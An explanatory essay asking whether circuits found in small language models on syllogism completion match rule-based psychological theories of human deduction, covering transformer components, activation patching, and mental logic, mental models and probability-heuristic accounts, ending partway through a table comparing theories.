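# Do Circuits in Language Models Match Rule-Based Accounts of Human Logical Inference?

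## What an inference rule is and what a circuit is

Deduction is reasoning to a conclusion that must be true if the premises are. Psychologists have studied how people do it for more than a century. One family of theories, mental logic, holds that people apply abstract rules stored in the mind. More recently, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out from a network's internal activity how it arrives at its output, have begun to ask a similar question about language models. These are the programs behind chatbots, and they produce text by predicting one word or word fragment at a time. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, traced how a small model completes simple deductions and concluded that its mechanism differs from the systematic rule use of human experts.

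One example carries most of the argument: "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore all A are ..."

The expected answer is C. A reasoner could reach it with a rule for concluding "all X are Z" from "all X are Y" and "all Y are Z". The reasoner matches X to A, Y to B and Z to C, and concludes "all A are C". The procedure does not depend on what the letters stand for, and the reasoner never considers B as an answer.

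A network could print the same C without any step that looks like this. A language model gives every possible next word a score, and many parts of the model raise or lower those scores. Suppose one part responds to the fact that B followed "A are" earlier in the text, and adds 5 to B's score. A second part adds 4 to C's score. A third responds to the fact that B has occurred twice, and subtracts 3 from B's score. B ends with 2 and C with 4, so the model prints C. The numbers are invented, and real models have hundreds of such parts or more. But nobody could tell from the answer to this one prompt which of the two procedures had produced it.

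### Validity and form

An argument is valid if its conclusion is true in every case in which all its premises are true. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2012) adopt this definition in their review of the psychology, *Theories of the Syllogism*. A valid argument can have a false conclusion if a premise is false, as in an example Kim and colleagues use: "All pilots are people. All people are blond. Therefore all pilots are blond." An argument with true premises and a true conclusion can also be invalid. "All cats are animals, some animals are pets, so some cats are pets" is invalid because replacing "pets" with "dogs" keeps the premises true but makes the conclusion false.

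An inference rule is a pattern that licenses a conclusion by the form of the premises alone. The best known is modus ponens, "if A then B; A; so B", where A and B can be any sentences. A step can be reliable without following from form alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* points out that the step from "Peter is Greg's mother's brother's son" to "Peter is Greg's cousin" never fails, but works only because of what "cousin" means.

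Modus ponens can also be used to reach the conclusion of the example above. Suppose a thing is A. It must be B, because if it is A, it is B. It must then be C, because if it is B, it is C. This argument assumes only that the thing is A, so all A are C. A reasoner might therefore reach C by one large rule or by a chain of small ones, so a theory that people "use rules" has to specify which rules.

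The example is a syllogism, an argument that draws a conclusion from two premises about "all", "some" or "no". The middle term, B in the example, occurs in both premises but not in the conclusion, which relates the end terms, A and C. Each statement in a syllogism has one of four forms, which logicians abbreviate with vowels: "All A are B" (A), "Some A are B" (I), "No A are B" (E) and "Some A are not B" (O). Each premise can have any of these forms, and the terms can be arranged in four ways, so there are 64 possible pairs of premises. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird count 27 that yield a definite valid conclusion about the end terms, assuming that there are some As, Bs and Cs.

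The form "all, all, therefore all", with the terms arranged as in the example, is called Barbara, or AAA-1. "AAA" means that all three statements are of the A kind ("all"), and "1" means that the terms are in the first arrangement, which logicians call the first figure. Aristotle treated Barbara as a "perfect" deduction, one that needs no further proof. Traditionally, the premise containing the conclusion's predicate comes first ("All B are C. All A are B."), as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Logic*. Kim and colleagues put it second so that the terms run A, B, B, C. Psychologists number the figures in more than one way, so the name Barbara is less ambiguous than AAA-1.

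A model that completes the sentence with B has drawn a valid conclusion by modern standards, because "All A are B" is the first premise and every statement follows from itself. Aristotle's definition of a deduction, however, required the conclusion to be something new. Experimenters who score B as an error are in effect following Aristotle, since the task is to connect the end terms.

### The parts of a transformer

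The language models in this literature are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the example, each letter is a separate token. The network keeps a long list of numbers for each token position, and its layers revise these lists in sequence. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use because it is easy to analyze, has 12 layers.

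Each layer of a transformer reads from a running sum at each token's position, called the residual stream, and adds its output to that sum. The sum consists of the token's initial numbers plus everything earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself.

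Each layer contains attention heads followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), also called a feed-forward layer. Attention heads move information between positions. For instance, a head at the last token might read what the stream holds at the position of B and write some version of it into the stream at the end. Where a head reads from is separate from what it does with the information, so two heads can read from the same B with opposite effects. One copies B forward and raises its score, while the other, a suppression head, lowers it. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and their outputs are added together. The MLP then processes each position separately.

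Most published circuits consist mainly of attention heads, partly because heads are easier to understand than MLP layers. Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of most of their analysis and called this a major weakness. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) mapped a circuit in GPT-2 small without intervening on the MLP layers, although the model could not do the task at all once they disabled every MLP layer after the first. A circuit made of heads generally depends on a good deal of computation elsewhere in the model that the researchers have not explained.

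At the end, the network turns the sum at the last position into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities, and the ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. In the invented example, C's logit is 2 higher than B's, so C is about seven times as probable as B. Because the logits come from a sum, we can say that a given head added 5 to B's logit, if we set aside a rescaling at the last step.

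An induction head is a common kind of attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head favours "sat". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines induction heads by two properties on random repeated text. They attend to the token that came next last time, and they raise that token's logit. An induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer that marks each token with information about the one before it.

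Olsson and colleagues stress that the pattern holds whatever the tokens are. In that sense an induction head ignores content, as modus ponens does, but it is not an inference rule. On the syllogism, a head that matches on the last two tokens, "A are", will predict B, and would predict it just as strongly if the text had begun "It is false that all A are B". Evidence that part of a model ignores content is therefore not enough to show that it follows a rule of logic.

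### Finding out what a part does

Where an attention head attends shows what information it might be using. To test whether the output depends on that information, researchers mainly use activation patching, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes as overwriting some of a model's internal activity during one run with activity saved from a run on a different input.

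In the invented model, the clean run uses the original prompt. The corrupted run changes one letter, as Kim and colleagues did: "All A are B. All D are C. Therefore all A are ..." This breaks the chain, so B is the only completion the premises support. The third part has no repeated B to act on, so B keeps its full 5. Suppose the second part now adds only 2 to C. For the patched run, the experimenter feeds in the corrupted prompt but replaces one part's output with its output from the clean run.

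| Run | Logit of B | Logit of C | Logit difference (C minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Corrupted | 5 | 2 | −3 |
| Corrupted, with the third part's clean output | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with the second part's clean output | 5 | 4 | −1 |

The corruption lowered the logit difference by 5 points. Patching the third part restores 3 of them, or 60%, and patching the second part restores the other 40%. The shares add up to exactly 100% only because no part of this toy model receives another's output. In a real transformer, later parts receive the output of earlier ones, so researchers turn to path patching. *MURANO* (2026), an article on software for such experiments, describes this as restricting the swap to what one chosen part sends to another.

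Wang and colleagues used the logit difference to test GPT-2 small on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Over 100,000 examples, the correct name's logit was 3.56 higher than the wrong name's on average, and it was higher in 99.3% of cases. The correct name's average probability was only 49% because many other words could follow, but the logit difference isolates the choice between the two names.

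It has a limitation that bears directly on rules and heuristics. Both patches in the table improve the difference, one by lowering B and the other by raising C, but the last column alone does not show which happened. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the separate logits for this reason. They also warn that patching finds only the parts that handle what differs between the two prompts. For example, replacing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that handle landmarks, while replacing it with the same words in Italian locates the parts that handle language.

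The direction of the swap also matters. Putting clean activity into a corrupted run tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting corrupted activity into a clean run tests whether the part is necessary to maintain it. A part can be sufficient without being necessary. If either of two heads could do a job alone, breaking one of them changes nothing, and an experimenter who tests them one at a time could wrongly conclude that neither matters.

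Ablation is a cruder method that removes a part's specific contribution without substituting activity from a chosen second prompt. The simplest way is to set the part's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value that the rest of the network may never have received, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results from it. They instead replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences. This removes the information that varies between sentences, such as which name appears, while keeping what the sentences share, such as the presence of a name.

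A circuit is a subset of a model's parts, with the connections among them, that carries out a task. The circuit Wang and colleagues found for the Mary and John sentences has 26 attention heads. Kim and colleagues call a circuit necessary if ablating its heads lowers performance while the rest of the model stays intact. They call it sufficient if the model keeps its performance when they ablate every head outside the circuit. In practice, necessity and sufficiency are both matters of degree.

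"Necessary" and "sufficient" don't mean quite the same thing for circuits as they do in logic. A circuit is called necessary if removing it hurts this model's performance, but the model might still be able to do the task another way. Wang and colleagues found backup heads that took over copying the right name only after the experimenters had disabled the usual heads. A sufficient circuit, in turn, need not be the only one. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five models, varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits had different connections, yet they worked on one another's inputs, and in all but the smallest model a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Different connections are therefore poor evidence that two circuits carry out different procedures.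 I expect the same caution applies when comparing a circuit with a theory of human reasoning.

The logit lens reads the network's activations without changing them. It applies the network's final conversion step to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if the network stopped there, and lists the tokens that would score highest. On the syllogism, it could show B scoring highest at a middle layer and C scoring highest later. Readings from early layers are often gibberish, and a reading shows that information is present, but not that any later part of the network uses it.

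### Three separate questions

"Do language models reason like people?" runs together at least three questions, and evidence on one often passes for evidence on another.

The first is whether the answers agree with logic. Scoring the conclusions of people or models for validity measures this, and a program that had memorised the answers would score perfectly.

A second question is whether people and models make similar mistakes. Suppose both accept the invalid argument about cats and pets. A person might do so because the conclusion is believable, and a model because "some cats are pets" resembles sentences in its training text. The shared error would help predict what models get wrong, but it would not show that the causes are the same. Different errors would not prove that people and models reason differently, either. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language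 Models*, note that psychologists routinely attribute human mistakes to limits of memory or attention that hide an underlying competence, and suggest that some of a model's mistakes might be explained in the same way.

Rules and circuits concern the third question, whether the same kind of process produces the answers. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird distinguish what a reasoner computes from how it computes it. The theory that people match premises to a stored pattern and the theory that a model suppresses a wrong candidate are both claims about how. Millière and Buckner argue that the match between inputs and outputs provides too little evidence about mechanism to settle such claims, and that researchers have to intervene on the network.

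Researchers can copy the activity of one small part of a language model from one syllogism into another, but nobody can do this with a human brain. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird called an account of how neurons carry out reasoning "utopian" for the time being, and theories of human deduction rest mostly on which problems people find hard and which mistakes they make. The third question therefore compares findings from inside a network with theories that psychologists have inferred largely from behaviour.

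## The view that people reason with abstract rules

Mental logic was long the standard view of deduction in psychology. Johnson-Laird, who became its best-known critic, calls the idea "long-standing, plausible, influential" and recalls that psychologists once saw their job as finding out which logic people used. Two groups developed the idea in enough detail to test it. Lance Rips built a computer model of deduction called PSYCOP, while Martin Braine, David O'Brien and their collaborators listed simple inferences that they think nearly everybody makes.

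The main reason to believe in such rules is that people can reason about things they know nothing about. Suppose someone learns that if a process is nondeterministic, it runs in polynomial time, and that a particular process is nondeterministic. They can conclude that it runs in polynomial time without understanding either term (Johnson-Laird, 2010, *Deductive reasoning*). Neither knowledge of computing nor memory of a similar case can explain this. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird give the example of Sudoku, a number puzzle that requires pure deduction and no arithmetic. People with no training in logic solve it for fun.

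However, people could reason abstractly without using rules, and Johnson-Laird thinks they do. Geurts argues in *Logical reasoning* that psychologists on both sides have wrongly assumed that a mental logic must be a set of inference rules, whereas most logicians define logic more broadly. He thinks the case for mental logic is stronger under the broader definition. To support the claim that people use rules in particular, Rips and Braine needed to predict which arguments people would find hard and which intermediate conclusions they would draw.

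### How PSYCOP finds a proof

Rips (1994), in *The psychology of proof*, argues that people deduce by constructing mental proofs. He treats a proof as an actual unit in memory that links the given information to a conclusion. His model, PSYCOP, keeps the premises in working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. If the experimenter supplies a conclusion to judge, PSYCOP also stores it as a goal.

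The rules in this view belong to a type of system that logicians call natural deduction. Some remove words such as "and", "or", "if" and "not", and others introduce them. For instance, one rule lets a person infer A from "A and B", and another lets them infer "A and B" from the separate premises A and B.

The second of these rules would cause trouble if it could be applied without limit. The premises "If the printer works, it has ink" and "The printer works" imply that the printer has ink. They also imply that the printer has ink and has ink, and so on without end. Johnson-Laird considers this a problem for any theory based on logic, since no sane person draws such repetitive conclusions.

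PSYCOP avoids the problem by restricting when each rule can run. Forward rules run as soon as the premises match them, while backward rules run only when they are needed to prove a goal. For example, to prove "A and B", PSYCOP creates two subgoals, proving A and proving B. The rule that introduces "and" works only backward, so it never produces an endless list. Modus ponens works in both directions.

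Older artificial intelligence programs used rules in the same two directions. In Johnson-Laird's example of such a program, all teachers are readers. A forward rule adds "Pat is a reader" to the database when someone enters "Pat is a teacher". A backward rule runs only when a user asks whether Viv is a reader, and then searches for evidence that Viv is a teacher.

PSYCOP can also make suppositions, which are assumptions made for the sake of argument. The table shows how PSYCOP would prove an argument that Johnson-Laird uses: if the printer works, it has ink; it has no ink; so it does not work.

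| Line | Contents of working memory | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the printer works, it has ink. | Premise |
| 2 | The printer has no ink. | Premise |
| 3 | Goal: the printer does not work. | The conclusion to judge |
| 4 | Suppose the printer works. | Backward rule: to prove "not A", suppose A and look for a contradiction |
| 5 | The printer has ink. | Modus ponens, from lines 1 and 4 |
| 6 | Lines 2 and 5 contradict each other. | Comparison of the two lines |
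| 7 | The printer does not work. | The supposition in line 4 led to a contradiction |

PSYCOP derives nothing between lines 2 and 3 because no forward rule matches. Modus ponens requires "the printer works", which is not in the premises. PSYCOP supposes it only because of the goal.

The form of this argument, "if A then B; not B; so not A", is called modus tollens. Many logic textbooks treat it as a separate rule. PSYCOP has no such rule and must derive the conclusion by a longer route, through a supposition. Rips uses this to explain why people do much worse on modus tollens than on modus ponens. Evans, in *Deductive Reasoning*, pools 11 studies in which a total of 457 participants judged arguments about letters and numbers. They accepted modus ponens nearly 100% of the time and modus tollens only about 60%, although both are valid.

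The syllogism "All A are B; all B are C; so all A are C" is much easier for PSYCOP. Rips gave it a forward rule that goes straight from the two premises to the conclusion, so it doesn't need to chain modus ponens.

### From rules to acceptance rates

According to Rips, people who have these rules still miss some valid conclusions because each rule is available only some of the time. A person may fail to retrieve a rule or fail to see that it applies. If missing one rule does not make a person more likely to miss another, the chance of finding a proof can be calculated by multiplying the probabilities that each of its rules is available.

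Suppose availability is 0.95 for modus ponens, 0.60 for the rule for proving a negative, and 0.90 for the rule for inferring A from "A and B". These values are invented.

| Argument | Rules in the proof | Predicted chance of a proof |
|---|---|---|
| If the printer works, it has ink. It works. So it has ink. | Modus ponens | 0.95 |
| If the printer works, it has ink. It has no ink. So it does not work. | Modus ponens, proving a negative | 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57 |
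| If the printer works, it has ink and paper. It has no ink. So it does not work. | Modus ponens, proving a negative, removing "and" | 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.51 |

The first two predictions come close to Evans's figures, but they don't test the theory, because anyone can choose two values to match two results. Only the last row tests it, and only if the value for "and" has already been estimated from other arguments. A full prediction must also allow for guessing. If a fifth of the people who find no proof say that the conclusion follows anyway, the prediction in the last row rises from 51% to 61%.

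Rips tested this on people with no training in logic, who judged whether the conclusions of various propositional arguments (arguments whose validity depends on "and", "or", "if" and "not") had to be true. He estimated each rule's availability from their judgments, then compared the model's predicted acceptance rates with the observed ones. He considers the fit good. Some agreement was guaranteed because he fitted the availabilities to the same judgments he was predicting, but close agreement was not, since each rule had to keep one value across every argument that used it.

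Rips also had people follow and remember proofs. These experiments are valuable because they test something other than whether people accept an argument. If a proof is a unit in memory, its structure should affect what people recall of it, whereas a theory that predicts only "yes" and "no" answers makes no prediction about recall. Rips counts these results in favour of the model too.

### Braine and O'Brien's schemas

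Braine and O'Brien call their rules schemas, and they try to explain a narrower set of inferences than Rips does, those that people make routinely and almost without error in conversation, reading and tests. One schema goes from "A or B" and "not A" to B. Another goes from "not both A and B" and A to "not B". The main schemas run whenever the premises match. A few others, such as joining two sentences with "and", run only when the result lets a main schema run or completes the answer. Reasoning from suppositions is not part of this basic routine, and Braine and O'Brien expect people to differ much more in how well they do it.

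Their list leaves out the valid step from A to "A or B". People seldom take that step unprompted, and Johnson-Laird observes that it loses information. PSYCOP also treats the step as unnatural for people, but includes it as a backward rule with low availability.

Yang and Braine (1996), in *Mental Predicate Logic*, tested ten schemas from an extension of the theory to predicate logic, which covers statements with words like "all" and "some". They wrote 64 problems, most fairly simple, and gave them to three groups of 20 people. Each problem listed one or more facts and then a conclusion. Participants judged whether the conclusion was true or false, then rated the problem's difficulty on a 7-point scale.

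The participants got fewer than 3% of the answers wrong, as the theory predicts for inferences that everyone can make. Errors were too rare to show which problems were harder, so Yang and Braine relied on the difficulty ratings. Average rated difficulty correlated at 0.8 with the number of steps the theory required, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation remained significant after they allowed for other differences, such as problem length.

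They then gave each schema its own difficulty weight and added up the weights for each problem. (This has the same mathematical form as multiplying availabilities, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.) The correlation rose to about 0.93, or 0.8 with length taken into account. Ten adjustable weights can fit a lot of data, so the checks on this result matter more than the correlation. When Yang and Braine tested the weights across the three groups, the correlations barely changed. When they replaced the ten weights with two, one for the easier schemas and one for the harder ones, the correlation fell by only about 0.1. When they sorted the schemas into two sets without regard to the order of difficulty, the prediction failed.

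That last check is good evidence that some of these inferences are consistently harder than others, but weaker evidence that people use these particular steps to get from premises to conclusion. A rival theory could predict the same ratings if its procedure also took more work on the same problems.

Asking people for their intermediate conclusions gives more direct evidence of the steps in their reasoning. Suppose people are told that a blackboard has a K or an M on it, that it has no K, that if it has an M it has a T, and that it does not have both a T and an R. The schemas yield M, then T, then "no R". Braine, O'Brien and colleagues (1995), in *Predicting Intermediate and Multiple Conclusions in Propositional Logic Inference Problems*, had people write down what they inferred as they worked through problems of this kind. They report that people largely wrote the conclusions that the schemas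 predicted. This method could not test a theory that predicts only the final answer. Writing down conclusions may also encourage people to reason in sentences when they otherwise would not.

Reading provides a test without that drawback. Lea and colleagues, in *Predicting propositional logic inferences in text comprehension*, gave people stories in which some unstated information followed from the text by the schemas. The readers had to say whether a final sentence made sense, which required the inference, and whether a piece of information had appeared in the story or had to be inferred. They made the inferences easily and often believed they had read what they had inferred. A second experiment repeated the other task without the question about the final sentence, in case that question had prompted people to reason. Results like these suggest that the simple inferences are automatic, but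 they don't show what kind of process produces them.

O'Brien, Braine and Yang, in *Propositional reasoning by mental models?* (1994), compared their theory directly with its main rival, which holds that people reason by imagining the possibilities that the premises allow. In two experiments, people did not make invalid inferences that the rival theory predicted, and they routinely made valid ones that it predicted would be too difficult. This is the strongest kind of evidence that the schema theorists have, because the two theories made opposite predictions about the same problems. How strongly it counts against the rival theory depends on whether O'Brien and his colleagues derived that theory's predictions correctly, and its supporters published a reply in the same year.

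### Errors and the risk of explaining everything

According to mental logic, people may make a mistake because they lack the rule, because they have it but don't retrieve it, or because they apply their rules correctly to premises they have read differently from the experimenter. Errors on modus tollens illustrate the first two explanations. The third matters most when people accept invalid arguments, because none of the rules leads to an invalid conclusion.

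In the experiments that Evans pools, university students accepted two invalid forms about 40% of the time: "if A then B; B; so A" and "if A then B; not A; so not B". On the mental logic account, some of them took "if" to mean "if and only if", which makes both arguments valid. People often read "if" this way. Someone who hears "if you wash my car, I will give you ten dollars" will assume that they get nothing if they don't wash it. Evans reports that people accept "not A; so not B" much more often when the "if" sentence is a promise, a threat or a claim about causes. This supports the explanation, because those are the cases where the content of the sentence makes "if and only if" a more reasonable reading.

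The same defence works less well for syllogisms. In a study by Evans and colleagues, 77% of students accepted the invalid argument "All A are B; all B are C; so all C are A". A defender can suppose that they took "All A are B" to mean that the As and the Bs are the same things. But "some C are A" also follows on that reading, and on the ordinary reading if there are any As, yet only 47% accepted it. The defender can reply that "some" suggests "not all" in conversation, so a person who thinks that all C are A might reject "some C are A". That may be true, but the defender then needs two assumptions about reading to explain two results. Evans notes a simpler explanation, that people favour conclusions with the same quantifier as the premises.

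The effect of belief is a different problem for this view. Evans and colleagues found in 1983 that 71% of people accepted an invalid syllogism when its conclusion was believable, but only 10% accepted one of the same form when its conclusion was unbelievable. For valid arguments, the figures were 89% and 56%. Suppose people accept a conclusion when they find a proof, and otherwise go by belief, accepting it at the rate for invalid arguments. They would then have found a proof 62% of the time when the conclusion was believable and 51% of the time when it was unbelievable. These estimates are fairly close, so this rough calculation is compatible with people using rules. But it attributes the effect of belief entirely to something other than the rules.

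Content affects whether people accept even modus ponens, which should be the easiest inference for the theory to explain. *Knowledge of Examples Affects Conditional Reasoning with Mathematical Content (2025)* contrasts two arguments of this form. People tend to accept that water at 0°C will freeze when told that water freezes if it is at 0°C. They are less willing to accept that a dropped cup will break when told that a cup breaks if someone drops it, because they can easily think of a metal cup. A rule that depends only on form should apply equally to both arguments.

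Defenders can reply that the rule does apply but people doubt the premise about cups. Politzer and Braine made a similar argument in 1991 about experiments in which extra information stopped people from drawing valid conclusions. But the standard instructions tell participants to assume that the premises are true, so the reply is right only if many participants disregard this instruction. An experimenter could check this by asking people separately how strongly they believe each premise.

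A single surprising acceptance rate will not refute mental logic, because somebody can always lower an availability or propose another reading. A pattern across arguments could refute it, or at least PSYCOP. Every availability is at most 1, so adding a rule to a proof can never raise the predicted chance of finding it. If people found the argument about ink and paper easier than the one about ink alone, no choice of availabilities would fit, unless an easier proof was missing from the theory. Mental logic is much harder to refute when it explains errors by how people read the sentences, because neither Rips nor Braine has a rule that determines those readings in advance. Johnson-Laird makes this point about natural language in general, arguing that one sentence can express many different propositions and that grammar alone does not determine which.

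Johnson-Laird published a critique of the book in 1997, and Rips answered in *Goals for a Theory of Deduction*. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird later judged PSYCOP inadequate for syllogisms, along with the eleven other theories they compared.

### Experts and untrained reasoners

The standard experiment on deduction excludes anyone with formal training in logic. Evans explains that if logic is the basis of everyday rationality, everyone should comply with it, trained or not. The evidence for mental logic therefore concerns rules that untrained people apply without knowing it. For example, they accept modus ponens nearly every time, though few could name it.

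Nobody disputes that experts can use logical rules explicitly. A logician can recognise modus tollens, name it and cite it as the reason for a step in a proof. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird recall a BBC broadcast of a debate among monks, who were adept at putting their arguments into syllogisms. But the fact that someone has learned a rule from a teacher is no evidence that everyone else already has it. A written proof also records how an expert justifies a conclusion, which may differ from how the expert reached it.

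Experts know more about their subject as well as more logic, and knowing the subject can improve their reasoning without any new rule. Take the argument "If a number is divisible by 4, it is even; this number is even; so it is divisible by 4". A student can reject it by remembering that 6 is even but not divisible by 4. *Knowledge of Examples Affects Conditional Reasoning with Mathematical Content* reports that knowing examples affected how people reasoned even in mathematics, where one might most expect them to reason from form alone. A mathematician who gives the right answer may therefore have used a rule, a remembered example or both.

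This matters for the claim by Kim and colleagues that a small language model's mechanism differs from the systematic rule use of human experts. If they mean the steps that a logician writes down, the contrast is clear, but most people do not reason that way, and logicians may not either when they answer "all A are C" at a glance. If they mean the process in an expert's head, the experiments behind PSYCOP and the schemas do not describe it, because their subjects were not experts. A comparison with untrained people could draw on more data, including error rates and difficulty ratings to test a model against.

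## The view that people reason without such rules

When untrained people reason badly, they often draw the same wrong conclusion. In the experiments that Khemlani and Johnson-Laird pooled, 70% of the answers people gave to the premises "All A are B" and "Some B are C" were "Some A are C". That does not follow, because the argument has the same invalid form as the one about cats, animals and pets. Only 16% of the answers were the correct one, that nothing follows about A and C.

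None of the rules in mental logic leads to "some A are C" here, so a defender of the theory has to attribute the answer to guessing or to an unusual reading of the premises. Rival theories try to predict the answer. In one, people imagine a situation in which the premises are true and draw a conclusion from it. In another, they use shortcuts triggered by words such as "all" and "some". According to dual-process theories, people may also produce a quick answer and then correct it through slower thought.

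### Mental models

A mental model represents a possibility in which the premises hold. Johnson-Laird first proposed in 1975 that people solve syllogisms by building such models. A careful reasoner then looks for a counterexample, a model in which the premises are true but the conclusion is false.

Suppose all the artists are beekeepers and some of the beekeepers are chemists. Each cell in the table stands for one imagined person.

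| First model | Second model |
|---|---|
| artist, beekeeper, chemist | artist, beekeeper |
| artist, beekeeper | beekeeper, chemist |
| chemist | artist, beekeeper |
| | chemist |

The reasoner starts by imagining a few artists who are also beekeepers. The second premise requires a beekeeper who is a chemist. The theory assumes that people imagine as few kinds of individual as possible, so the reasoner makes one of these artists a chemist rather than adding somebody new. The model now contains an artist who is a chemist, so the reasoner concludes that some artists are chemists.

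To test this, the reasoner can split the first person into two, an artist who keeps bees and a chemist who keeps bees. Both premises are still true in this second model, but no artist in it is a chemist. The theory therefore explains both common answers, since people who stop at the first model give the wrong one and people who find the second give the right one.

Given the premises "All A are B" and "All B are C", every A in the model is also a C, and no rearrangement consistent with the premises changes that. People gave a valid conclusion 88% of the time. Syllogisms that need one model are generally easier than those that need two, and those that need three are the hardest.

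People can use counterexamples. When told that more than half the people in a room speak English and more than half speak Spanish, they tend to deny that more than half must speak both. With pen and paper, they draw a counterexample, such as ten people of whom six speak each language and only two speak both. In another experiment, Bucciarelli and Johnson-Laird gave participants cut-out shapes to reason with. Everyone built more than one model for at least one problem, but some did so for 75% of the problems and one person for only 8%. The theory originally held that people routinely search for counterexamples, but Khemlani and Johnson-Laird concede that they do not.

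*Logic, probability, and human reasoning* (Johnson-Laird, Khemlani and Goodwin, 2015) raises a broader objection to rules. In standard logic, new information never makes a valid conclusion invalid. Suppose someone believes that if the trigger was pulled, the gun fired, and that the trigger was pulled, but then learns that the gun did not fire. Most people look for an explanation, such as an empty chamber, and withdraw the conclusion that the gun fired. A rule theorist can answer that these people have given up a premise and kept modus ponens. That seems right, but the rules do not determine which premise to give up.

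A better test is an error that mental model theory predicts and valid rules do not. Mental models represent what is true in each possibility and leave out what is false. For example, suppose exactly one of these statements is true: "all the coins are copper" or "some of the coins are copper". People's models include a possibility in which all the coins are copper. But if all of them are copper, then some of them are too, which makes both statements true. The only real possibility is that some but not all are copper. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird report that people commit systematic fallacies of this sort. A set of valid rules could be slow or incomplete, but it would produce these fallacies only if people misread the statements.

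The difference between models and rules is less sharp for ordinary syllogisms. Stenning and Yule showed in 1997 that the same method can work with either. Given "Some A are B" and "All B are C", the reasoner first identifies a thing that must exist, one that is both A and B, and then uses the second premise to conclude that it is also C. In a diagram, this thing lies inside the B circle, which lies inside the C circle. In sentences, the thing is B and everything that is B is C, so it is C by modus ponens. A person's answers alone would not show which version they had used.

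### Probability heuristics

Mental-model and mental-rule theories both assume that people are trying to reason logically. Chater and Oaksford (1999), in *The Probability Heuristics Model of Syllogistic Reasoning*, start from everyday inference, where conclusions are usually uncertain. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird will infer that Tweety can fly, then drop that conclusion after learning that Tweety is an ostrich. Chater and Oaksford propose that people use habits suited to such reasoning in laboratory tasks too, where experimenters count the resulting answers as errors.

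Their heuristics rank statements by how informative they are. A statement with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information, so one with probability 1/8 carries 3 bits and one with probability 1/2 carries 1. Most properties apply to few things, so a statement like "no teapots are violinists" is almost certain in advance and therefore uninformative. From most to least informative, the order is "all", "most", "few", "some", "no" and "some are not".

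Applied to "All A are B; some B are C", the heuristics work as follows:

1. Find the less informative premise and use its quantifier in the conclusion. "Some" is less informative than "all", so the conclusion begins with "some".
2. If that premise has an end term as its subject, make this the subject of the conclusion. Here its subject is B, the middle term, so take the end term from the other premise, which is A. The conclusion is "Some A are C".
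3. Set confidence by the more informative premise. "All" is the most informative kind, so the reasoner is confident and seldom answers that nothing follows.

This procedure predicts the common error without requiring the reasoner to imagine any artists or beekeepers. The same steps also give "All A are C" for "All A are B; all B are C" if the reasoner takes the subject from the first premise. That conclusion is valid, but the procedure doesn't check validity. The heuristics are as abstract as modus ponens, since they don't depend on what A, B and C stand for, but they differ from it because they often lead from true premises to a false conclusion.

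Chater and Oaksford also justify the heuristics using probability. They interpret "All A are B" as the claim that the probability of B given A is 1. If the probability of C given B is also 1, then so is the probability of C given A. A conclusion is probabilistically valid when the premises constrain the probabilities enough to establish it. By this standard, 31 of the 64 pairs of premises have a valid conclusion, compared with 27 in ordinary logic, and the heuristics usually produce it. The approach extends to "most" and "few", which Rips's theory cannot represent, and two experiments with these words supported the approach.

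After Chater and Oaksford estimated four parameters, the model accounted for over 80% of the variance in earlier data. However, they fitted only the conclusion's quantifier, so "All A are C" and "All C are A" counted as the same answer. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird add that people do better when they take the test again without feedback, and that some people are much more accurate than others. Heuristics that do not depend on validity do not readily explain either fact.

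Chater and Oaksford suppose that the heuristics generate conclusions, which a few reasoners can then test, perhaps with mental models or the rules of mental logic. Their theory therefore competes with rule-based accounts of most people's answers, but it is compatible with some people using rules.

### Twelve theories compared on the same syllogisms

In 2012, Khemlani and Johnson-Laird found twelve theories of the syllogism and called the existence of so many "a small disaster". They could score only seven, because the other five either made no definite predictions about errors or had no published predictions.

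The data came from six sets of results in which people drew their own conclusions from all 64 pairs of premises. Each pair had nine possible answers, made up of eight conclusions (four quantifiers, each with two orders of the end terms) and "nothing follows". An answer counted as common if at least 16% of responses gave it, since guessing would produce each answer about 11% of the time. A good theory should predict the common answers (hits) and leave out the rare ones (correct rejections).

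For "Some A are B; some B are C", which has no valid conclusion, two answers were common in the pooled results, "Some A are C" (61%) and "nothing follows" (33%). PSYCOP predicts only "nothing follows", so it misses one common answer but correctly excludes all seven rare ones. The mental model theory predicts both common answers, but also "Some C are A", which hardly anyone gave. The probability heuristics predict four conclusions, only one of which was common, and do not predict "nothing follows".

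The overall results, in percent, were:

| Theory | Main idea | Hits | Correct rejections | All predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal models | Build a model and reread the premises if it yields no conclusion | 63 | 90 | 84 |
| Conversion | Turn "All A are B" into "All B are A" as well | 44 | 93 | 83 |
| Mental models | Build a model and look for counterexamples | 95 | 74 | 78 |
| Atmosphere | Use "some" or a negative if a premise does | 51 | 85 | 78 |
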